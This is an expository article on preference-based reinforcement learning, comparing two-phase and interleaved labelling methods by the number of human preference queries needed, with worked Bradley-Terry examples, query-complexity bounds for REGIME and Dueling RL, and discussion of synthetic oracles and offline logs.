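# Learning Human Preferences Before Training the Agent: Does Separation Save Queries in Reinforcement Learning?

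## What a preference query is and what the two phases do

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays a video game, from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Engineers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to define success at these tasks in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted.

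Judgements take people's time, so researchers look for ways to need fewer. A two-phase method collects all the judgements first, fits a model of what people want, and then trains the agent on that model. An interleaved method keeps collecting judgements on the agent's own behaviour while the agent trains. Collecting all the judgements first may not reduce the number needed, because some may concern behaviour that the finished agent never shows. Judgements collected during training can also correct a mistake while it is still small.

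### Rewards, policies and queries

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent receives the state of its environment, takes an action and ordinarily gets a number called the reward. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its running example, in which the state is the image on the screen, the action is a move of the player's figure, and the reward is the game's score. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Policy optimisation means adjusting that rule so that the agent collects more total reward. A full run of states and actions is a trajectory, and a short piece of one is a segment.

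An agent needs a score to optimise, and a reward model supplies one. The model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in a state and an action and returns a number, which the agent treats as its reward. People provide the data for fitting it by answering queries. In the usual query, a person watches two segments as short video clips and picks the better one, and this answer is called a label. Christiano and colleagues also let people mark a tie, or say that they could not compare the clips, in which case the system threw the query away. Nobody had to score the clips, and people found it much easier to compare them consistently than to grade them consistently, especially on the robotics tasks.

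### From labels to a reward model

A label reports a choice, while the agent needs a number at every step. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Add up the modelled rewards over each segment and write R(A) and R(B) for the two totals. The model assumes that a person prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

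Fitting then means changing the reward model until these probabilities agree with the labels as well as they can. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 when the person preferred A, y = 0 when the person preferred B and y = 0.5 for a tie, the loss on one label is

$$-\left[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A)\,\right]$$

and training lowers the sum of this over all labels.

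Suppose the model gives segment A a total reward of 3 and segment B a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the person chooses B, it is −log 0.27, about 1.31. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the difference in totals equals the gap between prediction and label, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A surprising answer therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one, and a question whose answer the model already predicts with near certainty is mostly wasted.

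The formula uses only the difference between the two totals. Adding 5 points to the reward for every step would not change how two segments of equal length compare. Labels therefore do not determine the reward's zero point, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the modelled rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the agent on them.

The formula also overestimates human accuracy. When the totals differ by 10, it gives a contrary answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip produces a loss of 10 and changes the model a lot. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces the loss from the same slip to about 3. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, questioned the plain sum instead, because people remember striking moments and judge an event by what came before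 it. They kept the formula but used a weighted sum, in which the reward at each step can depend on the steps before it.

### The interleaved system of 2017

The usual reference point for interleaving is the system built by Christiano and colleagues, which ran three processes at the same time. The first ran the policy in the environment and trained it, with a standard algorithm, to earn more modelled reward. The second took pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and sent them to a person to compare. The third fitted the reward model to the comparisons received so far and passed the updated model back to the first. The segments people saw therefore changed as the policy improved.

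Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and the contractors who did most of the labelling took three to five seconds to answer an average query. The team asked a human rater 700 queries for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With 700 labels, the simulated robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. Most agents learned a good deal, but the one trained on human labels for Qbert never got past the first level. The team estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns.

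People labelled comparisons at a higher rate early in a run. A quarter of the robotics comparisons, and the first 500 on Atari, came from an untrained policy. After that, the labelling rate roughly halved each time the total training time doubled. This schedule was a compromise between having a decent reward model at the start and being able to correct it once the agent reached new states.

The system chose queries by ensemble disagreement. It trained three reward models, each on a different random resampling of the labels, and used each to predict the answers for ten times as many candidate pairs as people would see. It then showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the three models put the chance that a person prefers A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair is worth asking about because either answer will strongly contradict at least one model's prediction. If all three predict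 0.6, the answer is less useful for finding out which model is right.

This is a crude estimate of how useful a question is, and the evidence for it is mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random on some tasks. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of choosing queries on a simulated four-legged robot. Disagreement beat random choice, but choosing pairs to cover the recorded behaviour evenly did not.

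### The same parts, run one after the other

A two-phase method uses the same components in sequence. Engineers gather some behaviour, choose pairs of segments, collect the labels and fit a reward model with the loss given above. Then they freeze the model and train a policy on it. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, describe the common version in which all behaviour comes from a fixed record. They also fit a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour. The final policy maximises modelled reward minus a penalty for departing from this imitation policy. The penalty is needed because the reward model is unreliable where the record contains nothing.

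Kim and colleagues worked this way with human labels. They drew pairs at random from public datasets of robot and maze behaviour, labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset themselves, and only then trained the agents. Labelling took ten minutes or less for most of the datasets, and between one and two hours for the slowest.

Xu and colleagues give two reasons why the arrangement is popular. It is modular, so engineers can build each stage from methods that already work well. The reward model is also a "succinct and transferable definition of the task", which they can reuse. They add that it's easier to obtain one batch of labels than to supply tailored feedback throughout a training run. People don't have to be available while the agent trains, so training doesn't have to pause for their answers.

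A frozen reward also makes training simpler. In an interleaved system, the reward changes whenever new labels arrive. Christiano and colleagues chose their training algorithms partly because they cope with a changing reward. PEBBLE, a later interleaved method that Lee and colleagues tested in their benchmark, reuses old experience, so it has to recompute the reward for all of it whenever the reward model changes. A two-phase method avoids this work, but it can't collect new labels to correct the frozen model if the policy finds behaviour that the model scores wrongly.

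People were slow to adopt this version. All six preference-based methods for complex tasks in the comparison table of the survey by Zhang and colleagues needed a human trainer on hand while the agent learned. By 2026, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues) described reward learning followed by policy optimisation as the form the framework often takes.

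### Three things that separation can mean

The terminology in this literature is loose. Xu and colleagues cite the 2017 system as an example of "two-step" learning because it has a reward-modelling step and a reinforcement-learning step, but the two steps ran at the same time and labels kept arriving. It helps to distinguish three kinds of separation.

One way to separate exploration from labelling is for the agent, or someone else, to gather varied behaviour before anyone answers a preference query. PEBBLE, for example, first trains the policy to visit as many different states as possible, with no reward and no labels, because clips of an untrained agent moving at random give a person little to judge. Labelling and training then alternate, as in the 2017 method.

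The defining feature of a two-phase method is that people finish answering preference queries before the final policy starts to train. This separation of labelling from policy optimisation doesn't require an exploration phase. Christiano and colleagues, for example, tried a variant of their system that gathered all labels at the beginning of training.

All the questions can be fixed in advance, without using the answer to one to choose the next. Kim and colleagues did this when they drew their pairs at random. Questions chosen by ensemble disagreement can't be fixed in advance, because the reward models have to learn from some labels before their disagreements are informative.

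ReQueST, an older method, finishes all labelling before the agent acts in the real environment, but each batch of questions after the first depends on earlier answers. It builds a simulator from recorded trajectories, generates segments inside it, collects labels on them, refits the reward model and uses the new model to generate more informative segments. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) uses ReQueST as a baseline. Its own method replaces the loop with a single pass, in which a person plays in the simulator for about five minutes and then compares random pairs of segments from that play.

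| Method | Gathers behaviour before labelling | Finishes labelling before the agent trains or acts | Fixes all questions in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | No | No | No |
| PEBBLE | Yes, at the start | No | No |
| ReQueST | In part: recordings first, new simulated clips between labels | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

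If PEBBLE needs fewer labels than the 2017 system, early exploration may be the reason, in which case the result would not show whether people should stop labelling before training begins.

### What to count

Query complexity is the number of queries a method needs to reach a given quality, so it must be reported with that quality. Lee and colleagues compare methods at the same label budget. They score each method by the true reward its agent earns, divided by what an agent trained directly on that reward earns. A score of 1 means that learning from preferences did not reduce performance.

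Labels are the easiest thing to count, but they differ in price. Kazantzidis and colleagues timed two kinds of feedback on a car-racing task. Marking a single moment as good, neutral or unsafe took 1.66 seconds on average, and comparing two segments took 7.09. The best agent trained on quick marks needed 2,205 of them and the best trained on plain comparisons needed 500. By labels the comparisons look more than four times cheaper. By the clock the two come out level, at about 61 and 59 minutes. (The timings come mainly from one labeller, though a second, who served as a check, was about as fast.)

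The time needed per label varies even more between fields. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how individuals judge conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness, recorded an average of 56 to 57 seconds per judgement, excluding idle pauses. A thousand labels would take more than 15 hours at that rate, compared with a little over an hour at four seconds each.

Time spent waiting for questions is also part of the human effort. In the car-racing study, the best ReQueST agent needed 3,675 quick labels, which took about 102 minutes to give. The person also had to stay available for the further 242 minutes the computer took to generate the segments. A method that chooses each question carefully may therefore need fewer labels but still take hours of someone's time.

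A method can consult its judges less often without needing fewer labels from them. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from an algorithm that needs an answer in every round of training, which they call impractical with a human judge. Their improved version stores pairs of trajectories and sends out a batch only once the stored pairs have raised a measure of information by a fixed factor. Over T rounds of training, the number of batches then grows only with the logarithm of T, and several people can label a batch in parallel. But the paper cites a lower bound showing that, in the worst case, the number of labels must grow in proportion to T if the agent's accumulated shortfall in reward is to grow no faster than the square root of T. In the paper's test, which used computer-generated labels for the task of balancing a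 pole on a cart, choosing informative pairs within each batch sharply reduced the number of queries.

The last quantity is labels per policy. If 1,000 labels yield a reward model that trains one policy, the figure is 1,000. If the same model later trains nine more, say for robots with different motors, the figure falls to 100. A reusable description of the task should lower this number, provided that the model stays accurate on behaviour its labellers never saw.

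### Synthetic oracles, and why their counts may not carry over

Most published query counts come from experiments in which a program answers the queries. This program, called a synthetic oracle or scripted teacher, has access to the true reward of a benchmark task. It adds up the reward over each of the two segments and picks the one with the higher total. It answers instantly and for free, so researchers can repeat an experiment dozens of times and measure the result exactly. Luu and colleagues still used a synthetic oracle in their main experiments in 2026.

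An oracle of this kind makes no mistakes and always prefers one of two segments unless their totals are exactly equal. Lee and colleagues built flawed oracles for comparison. One answers at random more often when the totals are close. Another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a third skips pairs in which neither segment shows anything useful, a fourth declares a tie when the totals are close, and a fifth gives more weight to the end of a segment. Methods that did well with the perfect oracle often did poorly once some labels were wrong. Ties and skipped pairs did not cause this problem, and they improved results on the four-legged robot.

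Results with human labels point the same way, though not on every task. On the 2017 robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as the oracle's and equally efficient. On most Atari games they did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often matched a synthetic set 40% smaller. People did better than the oracle at teaching a four-legged robot to walk, apparently because they were told to favour clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up on nine Atari games, found similar performance in most games, with people ahead in one and clearly behind in three. Some of those failures occurred because labellers tried to steer the agent by rewarding intermediate steps and so taught it the wrong goal.

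Human answers differ from a scripted teacher's by more than random error. Kim and colleagues compared their own answers with those of a scripted teacher on the same pairs and found high rates of disagreement. In a maze, for example, a person could see that the agent was heading the right way, which the script could not detect. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study with five volunteers, displayed each segment's true total reward as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most labellers still preferred the segment with the lower total, because high-scoring movement can look clumsy. Adding random mistakes to an oracle doesn't reproduce these disagreements, because the people were applying a different standard.

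Human accuracy also depends on which questions people get. In *CLARIFY* (2025), human labellers gave clearer and more accurate answers as the difference in true reward between two segments grew. This matters for ensemble disagreement, because Lee and colleagues found that selecting queries by uncertainty produced more near-ties than random selection did. The method outperformed random selection in their experiments, but they used a simulated judge, which labels near-ties as easily as obvious pairs. A person would probably take longer over the near-ties and get more of them wrong, so adaptive questions are likely to save less with people than oracle experiments suggest.

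## Exploring the environment before asking anyone

A new agent can learn how its environment responds to its actions by acting and watching the result, but it needs labels from a judge to learn what people want. An algorithm that asks for a label on everything it tries therefore uses some labels on experience that mostly teaches it about the environment. Exploring first and asking for labels afterwards avoids this, and theorists have proved that it lowers the bound on the number of labels in some settings.

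### Exploration without a reward

Reward-free exploration gathers enough experience to plan well for any reward specified later. Chi Jin and colleagues first studied the problem in 2020. A common technique gives the agent a bonus for going where it has seldom been. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, count how often the agent has taken each action in each state and shrink the bonus as the count rises. The agent plans routes that collect the largest bonuses, which take it to the parts of the environment it has explored least. Its record of these trips yields a model of the dynamics, meaning the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. If the agent turned left at a junction 100 times and reached the same corridor 90 times, the model estimates a 0.9 probability that turning left there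 leads to that corridor.

This exploration takes many trajectories, though nobody has to judge any of them. Suppose an environment has S states and A actions, and every trajectory lasts H steps. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (2020) gives a lower bound of order H²S²A/ε² trajectories for an algorithm that must be ready for any reward and come within ε of the best achievable total. With 50 states, four actions and ε = 0.1, that is a million trajectories before multiplying by H². A simulator can easily run that many, but a physical robot could not.

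### REGIME, step by step

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) presents REGIME, an algorithm that combines this kind of exploration with preference labels. The reward at each step must be a weighted sum of d features that the engineers specify in advance. For a self-driving car, these might include speed, distance from the centre of the lane and the gap to the car ahead. The engineers don't know the weights, so the algorithm has to estimate them from the labels. A judge compares whole trajectories and answers according to the Bradley-Terry model.

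1. **Learn the dynamics.** The agent explores without a reward until its model predicts next states accurately, on average, along the path of any policy it might follow. The model can be poor in states that no policy reaches often.
2. **Pick pairs of policies.** The algorithm uses the model to calculate each policy's expected features, meaning the average amount of each feature that the policy would accumulate. It picks the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered, and repeats this N times. These are all calculations on the learned model, with no new runs and no labels.
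3. **Run them.** The agent follows each chosen policy once in the real environment, which gives N pairs of trajectories.
4. **Label all the pairs at once.** The judge says which trajectory in each pair is better.
5. **Fit the weights.** Maximum likelihood finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable. This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss.
6. **Plan.** The algorithm returns the policy with the highest modelled reward. Engineers can also use any other efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm at this point.

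Answers don't affect which pairs the judge sees, so many people can label in parallel. The trajectories can be reused for a different task with the same features, but that task needs new labels.

Zhan and colleagues compare their scheme to PEBBLE, but REGIME, unlike PEBBLE, asks for no more labels once the final policy starts to train.

### The covariance matrix

Step 2 needs a way to measure which directions earlier pairs have covered. Write φ(π) for the expected features of policy π, a list of d numbers, and x for the difference between the expected features of two policies. The algorithm keeps a d-by-d covariance matrix Σ. It starts as a multiple λ of the identity matrix, and each chosen pair adds the matrix xxᵀ to it. The score of a candidate pair is

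$$\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}$$

which is large when x is long and points in a direction that Σ has little of.

Suppose the two features are speed and smoothness, λ = 1, and the first nine pairs each differ by 1 in speed and not at all in smoothness. The diagonal entries of Σ are then 10 for speed and 1 for smoothness. Another pair that differs by 1 in speed scores √(1/10), about 0.32, while a pair that differs by 1 in smoothness scores 1. The algorithm therefore chooses a pair that differs in smoothness next.

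The matrix tracks differences between policies because labels only give information about differences. If both trajectories in a pair are equally smooth, the judge's answer can't show how much smoothness matters.

### Why covering the differences limits the loss

The proof is short when the dynamics are known exactly. Let θ\* be the true weights and θ̂ the fitted ones, and let π\* be the best policy and π̂ the one that REGIME returns. REGIME chose π̂ because it scores at least as well as π\* under the fitted weights. Its loss under the true weights is therefore at most

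$$\langle \phi(\pi^*) - \phi(\hat\pi),\; \theta^* - \hat\theta \rangle \;\le\; \|\phi(\pi^*) - \phi(\hat\pi)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} \cdot \|\theta^* - \hat\theta\|_{\Sigma}$$

The left side shows that an error in the weights matters only in directions where the two policies differ. If the fitted weight on smoothness is badly wrong but π\* and π̂ are equally smooth, the error adds nothing to the loss. The inequality, a form of Cauchy-Schwarz, bounds the loss by the product of a coverage factor and an estimation factor.

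The coverage factor is the score that REGIME would have given to the pair (π\*, π̂). Neither policy was known while REGIME was picking pairs, but both were available to it, so the pair it picked in each round scored at least as high. Those scores can't stay high, because each pick enlarges Σ in its own direction, which lowers the score of similar pairs. The elliptical potential lemma, a standard result, limits the sum of the squared scores of the picked pairs to about 2d log(1 + N/d). After N rounds, the coverage factor is therefore at most of order √(d/N), ignoring the logarithm.

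The estimation factor measures the error in the weights, with more emphasis on directions where data are plentiful. More labels reduce the error but also enlarge Σ, and the two effects roughly cancel, so the factor stays at order κ√d, where κ measures how hard it is to infer a reward difference from a label.

Multiplying the factors gives a loss of order κd/√N. For a loss of at most ε, the number of labels must be of order

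$$N = \frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

When the agent has to learn the dynamics, errors in its learned model add to the loss. An error of ε′ in predicting one step can grow to hε′ in the predicted distribution of states after h steps. Longer exploration makes these errors as small as necessary, and it uses trajectories rather than labels.

### Comparing the label bounds

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, analysed an interleaved algorithm for a similar problem. In each round, it estimates the reward weights and the dynamics from everything seen so far and discards policies that can no longer be the best. From the rest it picks the two whose difference is most uncertain, runs both and asks for one label. The usual measure of such an algorithm is its regret, which is the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always following the best policy. Leaving out constants, logarithms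 and the horizon H, the regret is at most κd√T + S√(AdT). The average loss per round falls to ε once T reaches order

$$\frac{S^2Ad + \kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

Every round uses one label, so this is also the number of labels. REGIME needs about as many trajectory pairs in total, but only κ²d²/ε² of them need labels. The S²Ad term comes from learning the dynamics, which REGIME does with unlabelled trajectories.

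The size of the saving depends on κ, the largest value of 1/σ′(x), where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve and x is the difference in total reward. If totals lie between 0 and r, the difference is at most r, and

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{r} + e^{-r}$$

Zhan and colleagues write 2r in the exponents, but differences in their definition only go up to r, and they later describe κ as growing like exp(r). The figures here therefore use r.

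A large κ means the labels are too predictable. If one trajectory is worth 5 more than another, the judge prefers the worse one only about once in 150 comparisons. If it is worth 6 more, this happens about once in 400. Telling these two cases apart takes many labels.

The table works through an example with 50 states, four actions and ten reward features. The label counts are multiples of 1/ε².

| Maximum total reward r | κ | Interleaved bound | REGIME bound | Ratio |
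|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 102,600 | 2,600 | 40 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 109,100 | 9,100 | 12 |
| 3 | 22 | 149,000 | 49,000 | 3 |
| 5 | 150 | 2,363,000 | 2,263,000 | 1.04 |

Separation lowers the bound about 40-fold at r = 1, but only by about 4 per cent at r = 5, because there both algorithms use nearly all their labels to learn the reward. If the exponent contained 2r, the reduction would be only 12-fold at r = 1 and almost zero at r = 5.

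These figures show how the bounds scale, but they can't be used to plan how many labels to collect. At r = 1 and ε = 0.1, REGIME's bound is about 260,000 labels even without constant factors, while the simulated robots in the 2017 experiments learned well from 700.

The ratio between the two bounds is 1 + S²A/(κ²d), so separation helps most when the environment is complicated and the reward is simple. If the engineers know no useful features, every state-action pair needs its own weight, and d becomes SA, which is 200 in the example. The saving at r = 1 then drops from 40-fold to about threefold.

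The comparison also depends on which version of the interleaved bound one uses. The abstract of *Dueling RL* gives a smaller bound than its main theorem, with S²d + SA in place of S²Ad. Using the smaller bound would cut the saving at r = 1 to about 11-fold. The two algorithms also solve slightly different problems. Pacchiano and colleagues allow the judge to value a trajectory as a whole, even if that value doesn't break down into a reward for each step, while REGIME requires a value that does.

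### Comparing single actions instead

Total reward over a long trajectory can be large, and κ grows exponentially with it. Zhan and colleagues avoid this problem with a variant in which the judge sees one state and two possible actions and says which action is better.

The variant assumes that the judge compares the actions' advantages. An action's advantage is the total reward expected from taking it and then acting optimally, minus the total expected from acting optimally throughout. The best action's advantage is zero, and all others are negative. Advantages are usually much smaller in magnitude than total rewards because an agent can recover from most single mistakes, as a driver who steers badly for a moment can correct the error and lose only a little time.

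The formula for κ then replaces r with the largest possible absolute advantage. If trajectories are worth up to 5 but no single mistake lowers that value by more than 1, κ falls from 150 to about 5, and κ²d² falls from 2.3 million to 2,600. The algorithm needs that many queries for each of the H steps, but with the other quantities held fixed, the stated bound on the total grows as H³, compared with H⁵ for whole trajectories.

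However, comparing two actions by advantage is harder for the person judging, who has to foresee how each would turn out if the agent acted perfectly from then on. A strong chess player can often do this for two moves, but few people could do it for two settings of a robot's joints. The learned advantage function is also less reusable than a reward model, because it depends on the environment's dynamics as well as on what people want. Replacing the robot's motors could make it wrong even if the task stayed the same.

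### Good-or-bad labels and a fixed number of questions

Kong and Yang prove a bound that looks even stronger, because the number of labels doesn't depend on the target accuracy. Their algorithm also explores first and asks afterwards, but here the judge labels one action in one state as good or bad, and the true reward is 1 for good and 0 for bad.

The judge makes random mistakes. For each state-action pair z, let f(z) be the probability that the judge says "good". The pair really is good if f(z) is above one half. The algorithm is given a family of functions that contains f, such as all logistic functions of some known features, and has to identify f.

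The algorithm chooses its questions greedily from the pairs it recorded while exploring. For each recorded pair, it finds the widest gap between the predictions of any two functions in the family that nearly agree on the questions chosen so far. The pair with the widest gap becomes the next question. This resembles ensemble disagreement, except that the gap depends only on which questions have been chosen, not on the answers, so the algorithm can write the whole list before the judge sees any of it. It then fits f to the answers by least squares, rounds each prediction to good or bad, and plans with the result.

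The number of questions is of order

$$\frac{H \cdot \dim^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where dim measures the complexity of the family of functions and is of order d when they are linear or logistic in d features. The other quantity, Δ, is a margin. Kong and Yang assume that f(z) is always more than Δ away from one half, so no pair is close to a toss-up. If the judge is right at least 80% of the time about everything, they put Δ at 0.3. With H = 20 and dim = 10, the formula then gives about 22,000 questions before constants and logarithms. A judge who is right 60% of the time has a margin of 0.1 and needs about 200,000.

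The margin makes the number of labels independent of ε. After roughly dim²/Δ² labels for a given step, the widest remaining gap on any recorded pair is smaller than Δ. The fitted function can then no longer put a pair on the wrong side of one half, so every recorded pair has exactly the right reward. From then on, a more accurate policy needs only more exploration, not more labels. In REGIME, the weights can take any value, so they always contain some error, and halving ε quadruples the number of labels.

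Without the margin, the number of labels depends on ε. In an appendix, Kong and Yang replace the margin with a weaker assumption, which allows some near-toss-ups if they are rare. The probability that a policy meets a pair whose preference probability is within u of one half must be less than cuᵅ, where c is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. The algorithm then has to use a margin that shrinks as exploration grows, and the number of labels grows as (1/ε⁴) to the power 1/α. Even in the best case, α = 1, halving ε multiplies the labels by 16, which is worse than REGIME's factor of four.

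The result therefore suits tasks with a clear verdict, such as whether a robot completed a backflip, better than graded tasks, where some behaviour will always fall near the line between good and bad. Engineers don't have to know the margin in advance. The algorithm can start with a large guess, check whether the fitted function stays far enough from one half, and halve the guess if it doesn't, although the questions then arrive in several batches.

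A small simulation in the same paper shows the effect of choosing queries well. Reaching a policy within 0.02 of the best took about 70 queries when the algorithm chose them and about 200 when it did not. Getting within 0.01 took about 150 chosen queries, so higher accuracy still required more queries at this scale. With the number of queries fixed, the average error fell from 0.05 to 0.005 as the margin rose from 0.02 to 0.1. The experiment supports greedy selection, but it had no interleaved method for comparison and so doesn't test whether separation saves queries.

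### Does interleaving have to cost more?

The 40-fold figure compares two upper bounds. An upper bound guarantees that an algorithm will not need more than a certain number of labels, but the algorithm may need far fewer. Proving that interleaving must require more labels would take a lower bound that applies to every interleaved algorithm.

*Human-in-the-loop* (2022) comes closest to proving that interleaved algorithms must use queries to learn the dynamics. It considers algorithms that get feedback in every episode and proves that, over K episodes, their worst-case regret is at least of order (D + R)√K, where D measures the complexity of the dynamics and R that of the preferences. Because every episode brings a label, these algorithms use labels even while learning the dynamics. But the part of the proof that produces D never uses preferences. It shows that an agent needs many episodes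 to learn a complicated environment even when it sees its reward directly. The result therefore doesn't cover an interleaved algorithm that runs some episodes without asking for feedback on them.

*Dueling RL* suggests how such an algorithm might work. When the dynamics are known, its interleaved method needs only order κ²d²/ε² labels, the same as REGIME. An agent could therefore explore without labels, build a model of the dynamics, and then ask for labels while it improves its policy. If the model were accurate enough, the algorithm's label bound should be of the same order as REGIME's. The proven saving comes from separating exploration from labelling, not from stopping all labels before the final policy trains.

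Both algorithms choose their pairs by the same score, but the interleaved one considers only policies that could still be the best given the answers so far. If early answers show that driving on the pavement is always bad, it can skip further queries about different ways of doing so, while REGIME has to cover them all. The worst-case bounds don't reflect this advantage, but it could save many labels on an ordinary task.

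Neither approach can do much better than d² in the worst case when learning the reward. Pacchiano and colleagues cite lower bounds of order d√T on the regret of simpler problems with linear rewards, which nearly match their own result for known dynamics. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) proves a lower bound for estimating a linear function from noisy measurements. The bound holds even when each measurement is chosen using earlier results. Without features to exploit, the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of states, because the labels must determine a separate reward for every state-action pair. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) gives a lower bound of order SA/ε² comparisons for this case, and its own method comes within a factor of H² of that bound under stronger assumptions about preferences. REGIME's bound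 contains (SA)², so it is far from the best possible in this setting.

More recent interleaved algorithms also have label bounds that don't depend on the number of states and actions. The method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leaves the dynamics to a separate reinforcement-learning program, which can train as long as necessary without human labels. Their regret bound implies a label count of order κd³/ε². With the numbers from the table and the same κ, that is about 5,100/ε² at r = 1, twice REGIME's figure. At r = 5 it is about 150,000/ε², a fifteenth of REGIME's.

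Part of that reversal comes from a tighter estimate of the fitting error. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use an estimate with √κ where the one behind REGIME has κ. If the tighter estimate also works in REGIME's proof, as seems likely, REGIME's bound at r = 5 drops to about 15,000/ε². An equally improved version of the 2021 interleaved bound would be nearly eight times as large. The 4 per cent saving may therefore reflect a loose proof more than a real limit on how much separation can save.

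REGIME and *Dueling RL* both require finding the pair of policies with the highest score, which Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out is computationally intractable even in small environments. The proofs also assume that engineers know the right features and that some set of weights on them reproduces the judge's preferences exactly. For a robot that learns from camera images, engineers have no list of the right features. If they leave out an important one, REGIME may never produce a pair of trajectories that differ in it, and they can't detect the omission from the labels.

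Large reward ranges raise a different difficulty, and answers that arrive during training can help with it. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) traces the exponential factor in one such bound to comparison labels and notes that it disappears if the judge gives numerical scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, show how to avoid it while keeping comparisons. If two candidates are worth 5 and 4, they win 99.3% and 98.2% of the time against an opponent worth 0, and those rates are hard to tell apart. When the two are compared with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time. A useful comparison therefore needs an opponent of similar quality, and an algorithm can find one only by learning which candidates are good.

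Chen and colleagues start with a weak opponent, train a policy that beats it, make that policy the new opponent and repeat. They prove their result for single responses to a prompt, where there are no dynamics to learn. The number of labels grows with the seventh power of the reward range, r. Ignoring constants, r⁷ is smaller than κ² only when r exceeds about 7, but at r = 10 it is about 50 times smaller. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that avoids the exponential growth in a similar way, by measuring the shortfall in win rate instead of in reward.

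Interleaving alone doesn't achieve this. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) constructs a case with three options, one worthless and two good ones whose values differ by 2. An interleaved algorithm that always draws its opponent from a fixed policy, which nearly always picks the worthless option, can need a number of rounds exponential in the reward range to find the best option. When the opponent is the algorithm's own previous policy, regret grows only polynomially with that range. REGIME has to choose all its opponents before it has any evidence about which policies are good. Because it selects pairs with large differences in features, it will often match a good policy with a poor one, which makes the judge's answer easy to predict.

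## Asking about recorded or simulated behaviour

An agent can explore only where its mistakes do little harm. A hospital can't let a program experiment on patients, and few companies would let an untrained robot move freely around a warehouse. Engineers in these settings often have records of past behaviour, such as treatment histories or logs from earlier robots. They can show people parts of these records, or train a simulator on them and show people the behaviour it generates.

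Asking about either recorded or simulated behaviour saves steps in the real environment. Whether it also saves labels depends heavily on how a method picks its questions and on what the record contains.

### The pipeline for recorded behaviour

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, applied the two-phase sequence to a log of past behaviour. Their method, OPRL, which later methods modify, draws pairs of segments from the log and refits the reward model between rounds of questions. Once the label budget runs out, the reward model assigns a reward to every step in the log, including the many that no judge saw. Offline reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the log alone, keeping the policy's actions close to the recorded ones.

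Training on a log can produce behaviour that the log never shows in full. In one experiment, the log contained short trips by a simulated robot between random points in a maze, and the judge preferred segments that went counter-clockwise. Offline reinforcement learning joined segments together, so the trained robot circled the maze indefinitely, although no recorded segment contained a complete circuit.

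Shin and colleagues compared two ways of scoring a candidate pair (A, B). Ensemble disagreement is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of reward models that prefer A, so it is highest when the models split evenly. Information gain also accounts for how confident each model is. If one model gives A a 51% chance of winning and another gives it 49%, the judge's answer will barely help identify which model is right, and the information gain is close to zero. If the two models instead give A 99% and 1%, the information gain is about 0.92 bits. Ensemble disagreement did best in their experiments, although information gain looks like the better measure in principle.

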